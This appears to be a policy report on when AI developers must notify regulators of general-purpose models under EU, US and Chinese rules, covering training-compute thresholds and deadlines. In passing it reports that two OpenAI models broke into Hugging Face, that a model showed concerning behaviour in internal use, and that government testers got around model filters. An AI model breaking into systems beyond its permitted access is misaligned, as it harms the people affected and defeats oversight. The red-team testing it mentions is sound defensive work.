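# When AI developers should notify regulators of a general-purpose model: at planning, during training or at release

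## The stages of a model's development and what a notification can contain at each

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Since 2023 several governments have adopted or proposed rules that require developers of especially powerful models to tell a public authority about them. Under some of these rules the duty begins while the developer is still planning the model, and under others it begins during training or shortly before release.

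An authority notified of a model at the planning stage has months to prepare, but no one has yet observed what the model can do, and the developer may still cancel it. At release, the authority can get measurements of the finished model, but by then the developer has made most of the decisions that shaped it. How much useful information a developer can provide at each stage depends on how models are built and what the developer learns along the way.

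### What a notification is

In a notification, a developer tells an authority that a model exists or is coming, without asking permission or having to wait for an answer. Approval is much more restrictive. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration agrees. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed a government database of advanced models. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it but would not need a licence. The entry would be long for a notice, covering the model's size, training data, architecture, security measures and test results, among other things. A developer at the planning stage could fill in the intended size and the hardware but would have to leave the test results blank.

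Deadlines for incident reports run from the incident, so they have no fixed place in a model's development. Safety reports are for the public. California requires every frontier developer to publish one before or at deployment, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Government testers need the system itself. According to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

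The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU rules also treats notification, model evaluation, incident reporting and technical documentation as separate duties. Test access and test results require a model that runs, but notification doesn't, so lawmakers can require it at almost any point between planning and release.

### Training compute

A developer can state a model's training compute earlier and more exactly than any other fact about the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for a week, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

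Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as the model works through a very long series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many, or four.

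Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports the same figure.

Another way to reach the total is to multiply the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Meta used up to 16,384 chips and got about 400 trillion useful operations per second out of each. At that pace the whole run needs at least 67 days of uninterrupted computing. This method helps an authority because a company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either method, so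 long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would not bring Llama 3 405B below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since its total is almost four times as high. A developer whose plan comes to 8 × 10^24 would be less sure whether its model will stay under the threshold.

Many models now use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, a design called a mixture of experts. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. One model in its comparison, Trinity Large, was trained on 17 trillion tokens and has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Its training compute is therefore 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

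Opinions also differ on what to count besides the main training run. The European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples they discard. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, and training a larger model that the developer then distils into a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They note that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Their figures date from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run, so this part of their argument is probably weaker now.

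### From plan to release

Llama 3 405B is an old model by the standards of 2026, but Meta described its planning in unusual detail. Meta's researchers began by training small models, with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The largest of these budgets was less than a three-thousandth of the compute the final model would take. For each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest prediction error on text held back from training. They then fitted a curve, on which the best number of training tokens grows roughly as the compute to the power of 0.53, and extended it to the full budget. At this stage a developer knows the results of its experiments and has an idea of what it can spend, so a notice could contain little more than an intention. An authority could in principle still influence everything about the model, but it would have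 almost no information on which to base its decisions.

The developer next allocates computing resources. Meta's curve, extended to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, pointed to a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The error changes little near the optimum, so the team had some freedom and chose 405 billion parameters. At this stage the developer knows its budget, its chips and the model's design, and can estimate the compute well. It can still only estimate what the model will be able to do. Before the main run began, Meta forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school-level science questions, and the forecast was slightly too low.

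Notice at this stage comes early enough to affect precautions that must be in place before training starts, especially protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. It also involves a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues say that knowing about a new pre-training run well before release could help a competitor, and they suggest giving sensitive details to regulators in confidence.

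The large pre-training run builds the model's general capabilities. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with this run and treats anything the same developer later builds from the model as the same model, so one notice can cover several later versions.

A training run does not go exactly to plan. In one 54-day period, Meta's engineers recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected and most of those due to faulty hardware. They also changed the mix of training data during the run, adding more mathematics, more non-English text and newer web pages, and removing material that had turned out to be poor. Near the end they increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000. If Meta had described the data to an authority on the first day, it would have had to correct that description by the last day, though not the compute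 figure. From this stage on, a developer can also save snapshots of the unfinished model and test them, so an authority could ask for particular tests, or for better security, while training continues.

Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. Meta did this in six rounds, training the model on example answers and on human judgements of which of two answers was better. During these rounds the model learned to use tools and improved markedly at coding, and Meta added its safety measures. The developer can now measure capabilities, though the measurements go out of date with each round. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An early notice can therefore give the right number of operations and still lead the authority to underestimate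 the model. At this point the developer can still change the safeguards and the decision to release.

A developer's own staff usually use a model before any customer does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced future systems will all be used first inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that this stage is hard to regulate because it produces none of the user reports, press coverage or outside research that follow a public release. An authority learns of internal deployment only if the company discloses it.

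The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a system card, a technical report on a model, in April 2026. Signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February. Over the following weeks staff observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. Anthropic writes that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. The company was still training the model then, and it adjusted the training at several points with these incidents in mind. This is one company's account of one model, but in this case a notice due at release would have reached an authority only after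 the incidents and the changes to training.

Anthropic then gave the model to a limited number of partners for defensive cybersecurity and decided against general release. Selective access like this makes the date of release less definite. Anthropic released its next model in two configurations at once. According to its system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the relevant safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. While access is still narrow, an authority can influence who gets it next and on what terms, and its own testers can try the model.

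At public release the developer knows the final compute and its own test results, but it can only estimate how people will use the model and what they will find in it. If the public reaches the model through the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards later or withdraw it, and an authority can press for either. If the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3 405B in July 2024, it can no longer do either, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. The same project also produced versions that handle images, video and speech, which Meta did not release because it judged them not yet ready.

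### Why laws use compute as a trigger

Legislators who want notice of powerful models need a test that developers can use to determine whether they are covered. Legislators care about capability, but nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. A figure for training compute is available much sooner. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU set one at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10^26. The training compute of Llama 3 405B falls between the two.

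Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of thresholds based on training compute. Because large runs are expensive, developers plan them carefully and have a compute figure before training begins. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, assuming a low rental price for chips. At that rate, the main run of Llama 3 405B would have cost about $27 million. A developer also cannot easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. They concede that compute is only loosely linked to risk, because compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, and none of these correlations is tight. They therefore propose using compute only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer study, and test results should mostly determine which safeguards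 follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly assigns different roles to compute, capability and risk thresholds.

That seems right for notification, where a false alarm means only that the developer sent a short message unnecessarily. But it depends on the threshold being a fixed number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers a threshold that moves with the industry, with extra reporting for any model within, say, a factor of ten of the largest model in existence at the start of a three-month period. A fixed threshold catches more models every year as training budgets grow, and a moving one would avoid this. However, a developer planning a run for next year could not be sure whether the duty would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors train in the meantime.

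With a fixed threshold, then, developers can notify regulators at the planning stage. Whether this notice is worth having depends on how many planned models are never released and how early anyone can judge a model's impact. If developers cancel or merge a large share of their projects, an authority that collects plans will spend much of its effort on models that never appear. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* does not settle how large that share is, because its forecasts count released models. Anyone judging impact at the planning stage would have a reliable figure for compute and, at best, a forecast of a few test scores.

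## The European Union's rule: notify once it is known that the threshold will be met

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 ties notification to training compute, and a developer may have to notify the European Commission before training begins. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

### Articles 51 and 52

Developers have to notify regulators only about models "with systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must change this figure or add benchmarks when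 technical progress makes that necessary.

Article 52, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the developer to notify without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer can use its computing logs to date when a model crossed the threshold, but it is much harder to date when the company learned that a planned model would cross it. Managers might approve a budget in January, reserve chips in March and halve the planned run in May, and Article 52 does not define knowledge in a way that determines which of these dates counts.

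The preamble explains the early trigger in a passage reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page. Developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training is complete whether a model will pass the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office anticipate the model's arrival on the market and lets the developer start talking to the Office. The recital calls this especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, since the law may be harder to enforce after release. The recital does not suggest that the Office should approve the training run.

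Parliament and the member states' governments amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left the notification rule unchanged. The Commission's online edition of the Act labels passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Articles 51 and 52 carry no such label. The Omnibus postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same company developed both the system and the model inside it.

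### From compute budget to notice

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts. The Commission reasons that they already allocate compute before that point. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify. If it is below, they should track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify once they see that the total has passed or will pass the threshold.

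This monitoring matters most for models planned just under the threshold. A developer that expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify, even though the true total could exceed the threshold with an error within the permitted 30 per cent. A long round of reinforcement learning after the main run could also raise the total above the threshold, and the Commission would then learn of the model only after the developer had built most of it.

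The Commission's interpretation is stricter than the words of the Act. Article 52 refers to knowing that a model will meet the requirement, but the Commission expects notice once a developer can reasonably foresee that this is reasonably likely. The Commission also wants an estimate before training starts, whereas the recital refers to what developers can know before training is complete. The Commission's reading still seems better than one that requires certainty. A company can stop a training run at any moment, so no developer could be certain that a model will cross the threshold until it had crossed, and the clause about knowing in advance would have almost no use. A developer could object that an approved budget is only a plan, and the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

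The notice can be very short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. The Commission does not ask for the intended release date, the training data, the safeguards or the expected capabilities in this notice. The registry entry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would be far longer.

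Who must notify also depends on training compute. The Commission considers that, until it adopts further benchmarks, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not trigger the duty to notify even if it turns out to match the leading models, although the Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model. Read literally, Article 52 might require notification for any model with high-impact capabilities. A company that modifies another company's systemic-risk model can also have to notify, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original compute should use a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

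### How quickly a large run passes the threshold

On a large cluster, a great deal of training can happen in two weeks. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 chips and gets 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second out of each, the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3:

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

If the run lasts 90 days, it will use about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 31 times the threshold. The deadline for the notice depends on when the two weeks begin.

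| Event that starts the two weeks | Last day for the notice | Compute used by then |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate made 60 days before the run | 46 days before the run | None |
| Estimate made on the day the run starts | Day 14 of the run | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Run passes 10^25 FLOP | Day 17 of the run | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

A developer that makes its estimate on the first day of training has to notify only three days sooner than one that waits until training crosses the threshold. Requiring notice when this "becomes known" therefore gives useful lead time only if the developer makes its estimate well before the run, and the Commission does not say how long before. The requirement to act "without delay" should help, because a developer that has finished its estimate has little left to write. But a company that uses the full two weeks could have done 16 per cent of its training by the time the notice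 arrives.

Counting the deadline from the crossing would work even worse for a smaller model. Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would take only 11 days to train on this cluster, so the main run would end about six days before the notice was due. On the 16,384 chips that Meta actually used, the run would have crossed the threshold on about day 18, and the notice would have been due on day 32 of at least 67. As clusters grow, a deadline counted from the crossing falls later in the training of any given model.

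### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

Along with its notice, a developer may argue that its model should not count as a systemic-risk model even if it meets the threshold. In most cases, it would try to show that the model will be less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence, for example from a scaling analysis like Meta's for Llama 3. It also strongly advises developers to include other details relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and the tools it is expected to use. The developer bears the burden of proof. It cannot rely on planned safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

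A developer that notifies at the planning stage will find it harder to argue its case because it has only forecasts, which may be inaccurate. The Commission also assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A company that notifies nine months before release would therefore be comparing its future model with today's most advanced models, although competitors may have overtaken it by release. Article 52 allows developers to submit arguments only with the notification, so the company cannot wait for test results. The Act lets developers ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission designated on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

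Presenting arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties for systemic-risk models apply from the moment the model met the condition, which in the example above is the third day of training. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a time limit for this decision, so the training run could well end before the Commission decides.

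Speed will matter more as more models pass the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models raised the problem in 2025, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had written the code assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but noted that some estimates put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in the hundreds within a few years. They asked the Commission for a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption.

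Even after the Commission accepts its argument, the developer must notify again if there is, or will be, a substantial change in the facts behind the decision, or if it learns that the information it gave was substantially incomplete or wrong. This would seem to include a model scoring far above its forecast. The duty makes it less risky for the Commission to accept a forecast, because the Commission can reverse its decision once the model has been measured, though it depends on the developer to report that the forecast was wrong.

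### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary means of complying with the Act. Under its safety chapter, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a company that signs must confirm a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

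In the 90-day example, a first-time developer that notified on day 17 would have until day 45, halfway through the run, to confirm its Framework. If it had notified 46 days before the run, the Framework would be due 18 days before training began. Early notice also brings forward the deadline for explaining how the company will assess and limit risks. This matters less for a company that already has a Framework, since it only needs to keep it up to date.

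The Framework mostly describes the company's procedures, but for many kinds of risk it must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its existing models has reached. These estimates can be ranges or probabilities.

Test results come much later, in a Model Report on each model, which must also justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The company must give the AI Office this report by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it promptly sends an interim version. The Office might then receive the complete results three weeks after the public gained access to the model. During training, the company must run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as certain amounts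 of compute, but the Code sets no deadline for sending those results to the Office before the Model Report.

The Model Report must also describe, in general terms, how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ from present ones. The company must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The AI Office can therefore learn about future models from reports on existing ones, sometimes before any notice is due. The preamble to the chapter recognises that information about future developments may change.

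### Models that never reach the market

It is less clear whether a developer must notify regulators of a model that it abandons or keeps for itself. Article 52 places the duty on the "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, *and* places it on the market. Placing on the market means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Read literally, these definitions mean that a model still in training is not yet a general-purpose AI model, and the company training it is not yet its provider.

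On a narrow reading, the duty therefore concerns only models that a developer places on the EU market or intends to place there. A company building a model purely for its own research would not have to notify. Where the developer does intend to place the model on the market, notice can be due before then, since under recital 112 it is meant to help the AI Office anticipate that moment. Consistent with this reading, the European Commission's guidelines told developers to notify by mid-August 2025 if they were training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". The Commission's FAQ also refers to systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market".

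On a broad reading, developing the model is enough to trigger the duty to notify, whatever the company plans to do with it. Elsewhere in the same FAQ, the European Commission writes that providers must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk". Article 55, reproduced on Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page, requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Commission also considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. A company might lose control of a model, or thieves might steal it, before it is on sale. If the rule is meant to address such events, there is little reason to delay notification until the company decides whether to sell the model.

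The narrow reading, which makes intention the test, fits the texts better. Article 55 still refers to "providers", and one phrase in an FAQ is weak support for extending a legal definition. So a company that plans to sell a model in the EU must give notice once it can foresee crossing the threshold, even if it cancels the model a month later. If it cancels within the two weeks allowed for notice and before crossing the threshold, it probably has nothing left to notify, because the model will no longer meet the requirement.

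But intentions are hard to verify, and companies often decide late whether and where to release a model. The guidelines contain no test for a developer that says it has not decided. They allow a company to stay outside the Act by clearly excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. A developer that plans an American launch and later adds Europe would presumably have to notify when it changes its plan, perhaps long after training has ended.

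### Does internal use count?

According to the European Commission, internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Under recital 97 of the Act, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that do neither. If a company lets an unreleased model handle its European customers' complaints, the rule probably covers it. The position is less clear if the company's researchers use such a model to write the code for its next commercial product. That process could be considered essential for providing the product, but the Commission gives no example of this kind.

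*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the most detailed case for covering internal deployment, though it also gives arguments against and calls the question open. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The argument for coverage begins with the models that companies use internally, which tend to be their most capable general-purpose ones. To be useful, such a model needs tools, permissions and other software, which together with the model make up an AI system. Under the Act, a company puts a system "into service" when it supplies it for first use, including for its "own use in the Union". Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market.

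But the article on the Act's scope mentions putting systems into service, while for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Recital 97 also contains the exclusion for purely internal processes. Pistillo replies that excluding internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them would be odd, because the Act would then apply to a company's internal systems that used narrow, weaker models but not to those that used the most capable ones.

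Developers could also appeal to the exemption for scientific research. It covers only models and systems that a company builds specifically for scientific research and uses for that "sole purpose". Pistillo considers it narrow because any additional purpose disqualifies a model. The Act treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the company puts the system into service or on the market. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law to distinguish the two kinds of research. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while improving a production process counts as product-oriented. By analogy, using a model to build better commercial models looks product-oriented, though a court would not have to accept the comparison.

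The weakest step is probably "own use in the Union". A company whose researchers all work in California could use a model there for months without putting a system into service in Europe. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Pistillo also discusses parts of the Act that cover systems used abroad if their output is used in the EU, but the duty to notify applies to models, not systems. If OpenAI trained a model like GPT-4 today, it would have to give notice if it planned to sell the model in Europe, but probably not if it trained the model only for its own staff in the United States.

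Limited releases are easier to classify. Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners but decided against general release. If any of those partners received the model for use in the EU in the course of business, that would count as placing it on the market, even if it was supplied free of charge.

### Withdrawing a notice

Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines contain a procedure for withdrawing a notice. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists the documents that developers should submit through a platform called EU SEND. The list includes notifications, requests for reassessment and incident reports, but not withdrawals. A company can still tell the AI Office that it has cancelled a model, but these texts don't require it to.

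If a company gives notice and then cancels the model before training reaches 10^25 FLOP, the model never meets the condition for systemic risk, and the duties for systemic-risk models never begin. If the company cancels after that point, someone could still steal the weights. Under the Code, signatories must protect a systemic-risk model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, with an exception for models less capable than one whose weights are already public. Whether this applies to a cancelled model depends again on the dispute over models that never reach the market. The AI Office would want to know which of its notices concern models that no longer exist, and companies could meet a short duty to report cancellation with little effort.

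### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring the duty until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the power to evaluate extends to unreleased models. That power is of little use unless the Commission knows an unreleased model exists.

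If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and impose a fine. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer gains nothing legally by staying silent. Detecting the failure is harder. The AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, and these may be its best chance of learning about a large training run that the developer hasn't reported.

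On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its new powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Mätzler's experience, the Office had been very cooperative until then. Now it expected companies to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk and to have their documents ready. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which covers model evaluation, risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity.

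After OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A notice under Article 52 contains little more than a compute figure, so it would not have revealed the break-in, but it could have helped the Office identify which large models to ask about. The Code separately gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved.

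Outsiders cannot easily judge how well notification is working. Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. By early December 2026 it appeared to have published neither the list nor a count of the notices it had received. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how many notices arrived before training began, or how many concerned models that developers later dropped.

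## Rules in the United States and Asia: from reports on planned training to notice before release

Until January 2025, the US federal government required companies to report planned training runs. Unlike Europe's, this requirement covered models that a company meant to keep for itself. The American laws adopted since then mostly require information when a developer deploys a model or after something has gone wrong, and China requires it before a public launch.

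### Federal reporting on planned training, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. These were large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence.

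The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have to email the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time.

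Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering plans for the following six months. If a company planned a run well in advance, the Bureau would hear of it roughly three to six months before training. A run due to start on 10 October would appear in the April notice, 178 days ahead. One due to start on 20 October would fall just outside that notice and first appear in July, 97 days ahead. Notice of hurried plans could come after training had begun. A company that decided on 20 April to begin training on 1 June would not have to tell the Bureau until 15 July, when a 90-day run would be almost half finished. Under the European rule, notice of the same run would be due by 4 May.

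Fixed dates do have an advantage, because the Bureau would only have to establish whether a company had a plan on the reporting date, not when the company learned that its model would cross the threshold.

The quarterly email would only identify the planned activity. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would cover at least the topics listed in the executive order. A company could supply test results in later rounds, once it had a model to test.

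The proposal also covered cancelled plans. After reporting an activity, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters, so the Bureau would have learned of a cancelled run within about three months. The EU has no procedure for withdrawing a notice.

Companies would also have to report large computing clusters they owned or planned to acquire. The threshold was a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of its peak, a cluster of that size would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Companies usually order chips before settling the design of the model they will train on them, so a report on a cluster could reach the government even earlier than one on a training run.

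The Bureau said this information would show whether the defence industry could rely on American models, how well companies protected them, and which dangerous capabilities adversaries might use. It did not propose requiring companies to get its approval for training runs. It estimated that the paperwork would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 had to report.

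President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule, and no company filed a quarterly notice under it. The Bureau collected answers to its 2024 survey, but the Defense Production Act makes them confidential. Outsiders therefore have almost no evidence on whether early reports helped the government.

### California's vetoed duties before training

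While the Bureau was drafting its proposal, California's legislature passed a bill that went further. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, the bill required developers to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. They also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state's Attorney General.

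The Attorney General would have received a document before training that described the company's procedures but did not forecast what the model would be able to do. More importantly, California would have required companies to have protections for the model's weights in place before training began, whereas the Bureau's federal proposal would have asked companies how they protected their weights. Separate duties would have applied before the developer used or released the model, when it would have had to assess whether the model could cause serious harm.

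Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wrote in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that Newsom was concerned the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous.

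These objections concern which models are covered. They would apply equally to a duty that began at release, so they do not show that a duty before training comes at the wrong time. Even so, the bills that followed dropped the duty before training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. The main bills in California, New York and Michigan would all have required major developers to publish safety protocols.

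### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California adopted the first of the new laws, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model, but does not have to tell the state at that point.

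The developer must publish a report on its website before or at deployment. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions, and a large developer must add a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law sets no minimum interval between the report and the release, so officials may see the report at the same time as the public.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers of all sizes must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of weights or a loss of control, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

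The quarterly summary is the only routine report under SB 53 that can reach the state before a model's release, but it may still come too late. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and described it publicly in April. On a three-month schedule, a summary covering the first weeks of internal use could have been due as late as 24 May. The duty also concerns risk assessments, so a company could fulfil it without reporting each new model its staff start to use.

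Much therefore depends on how the state uses these summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Its original text differed considerably from California's law, but Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on the condition that the legislature amend it. According to *The new frontier*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York's rules closely into line with California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, also consider the remaining differences minor, though meaningful.

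New York's amended law takes effect in January 2027. Like California's, it requires a public report at deployment and periodic summaries on internal use, but developers will send the confidential material to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement that identifies the company and its owners. The office will learn from it which companies build the most powerful models, but not which models they are planning.

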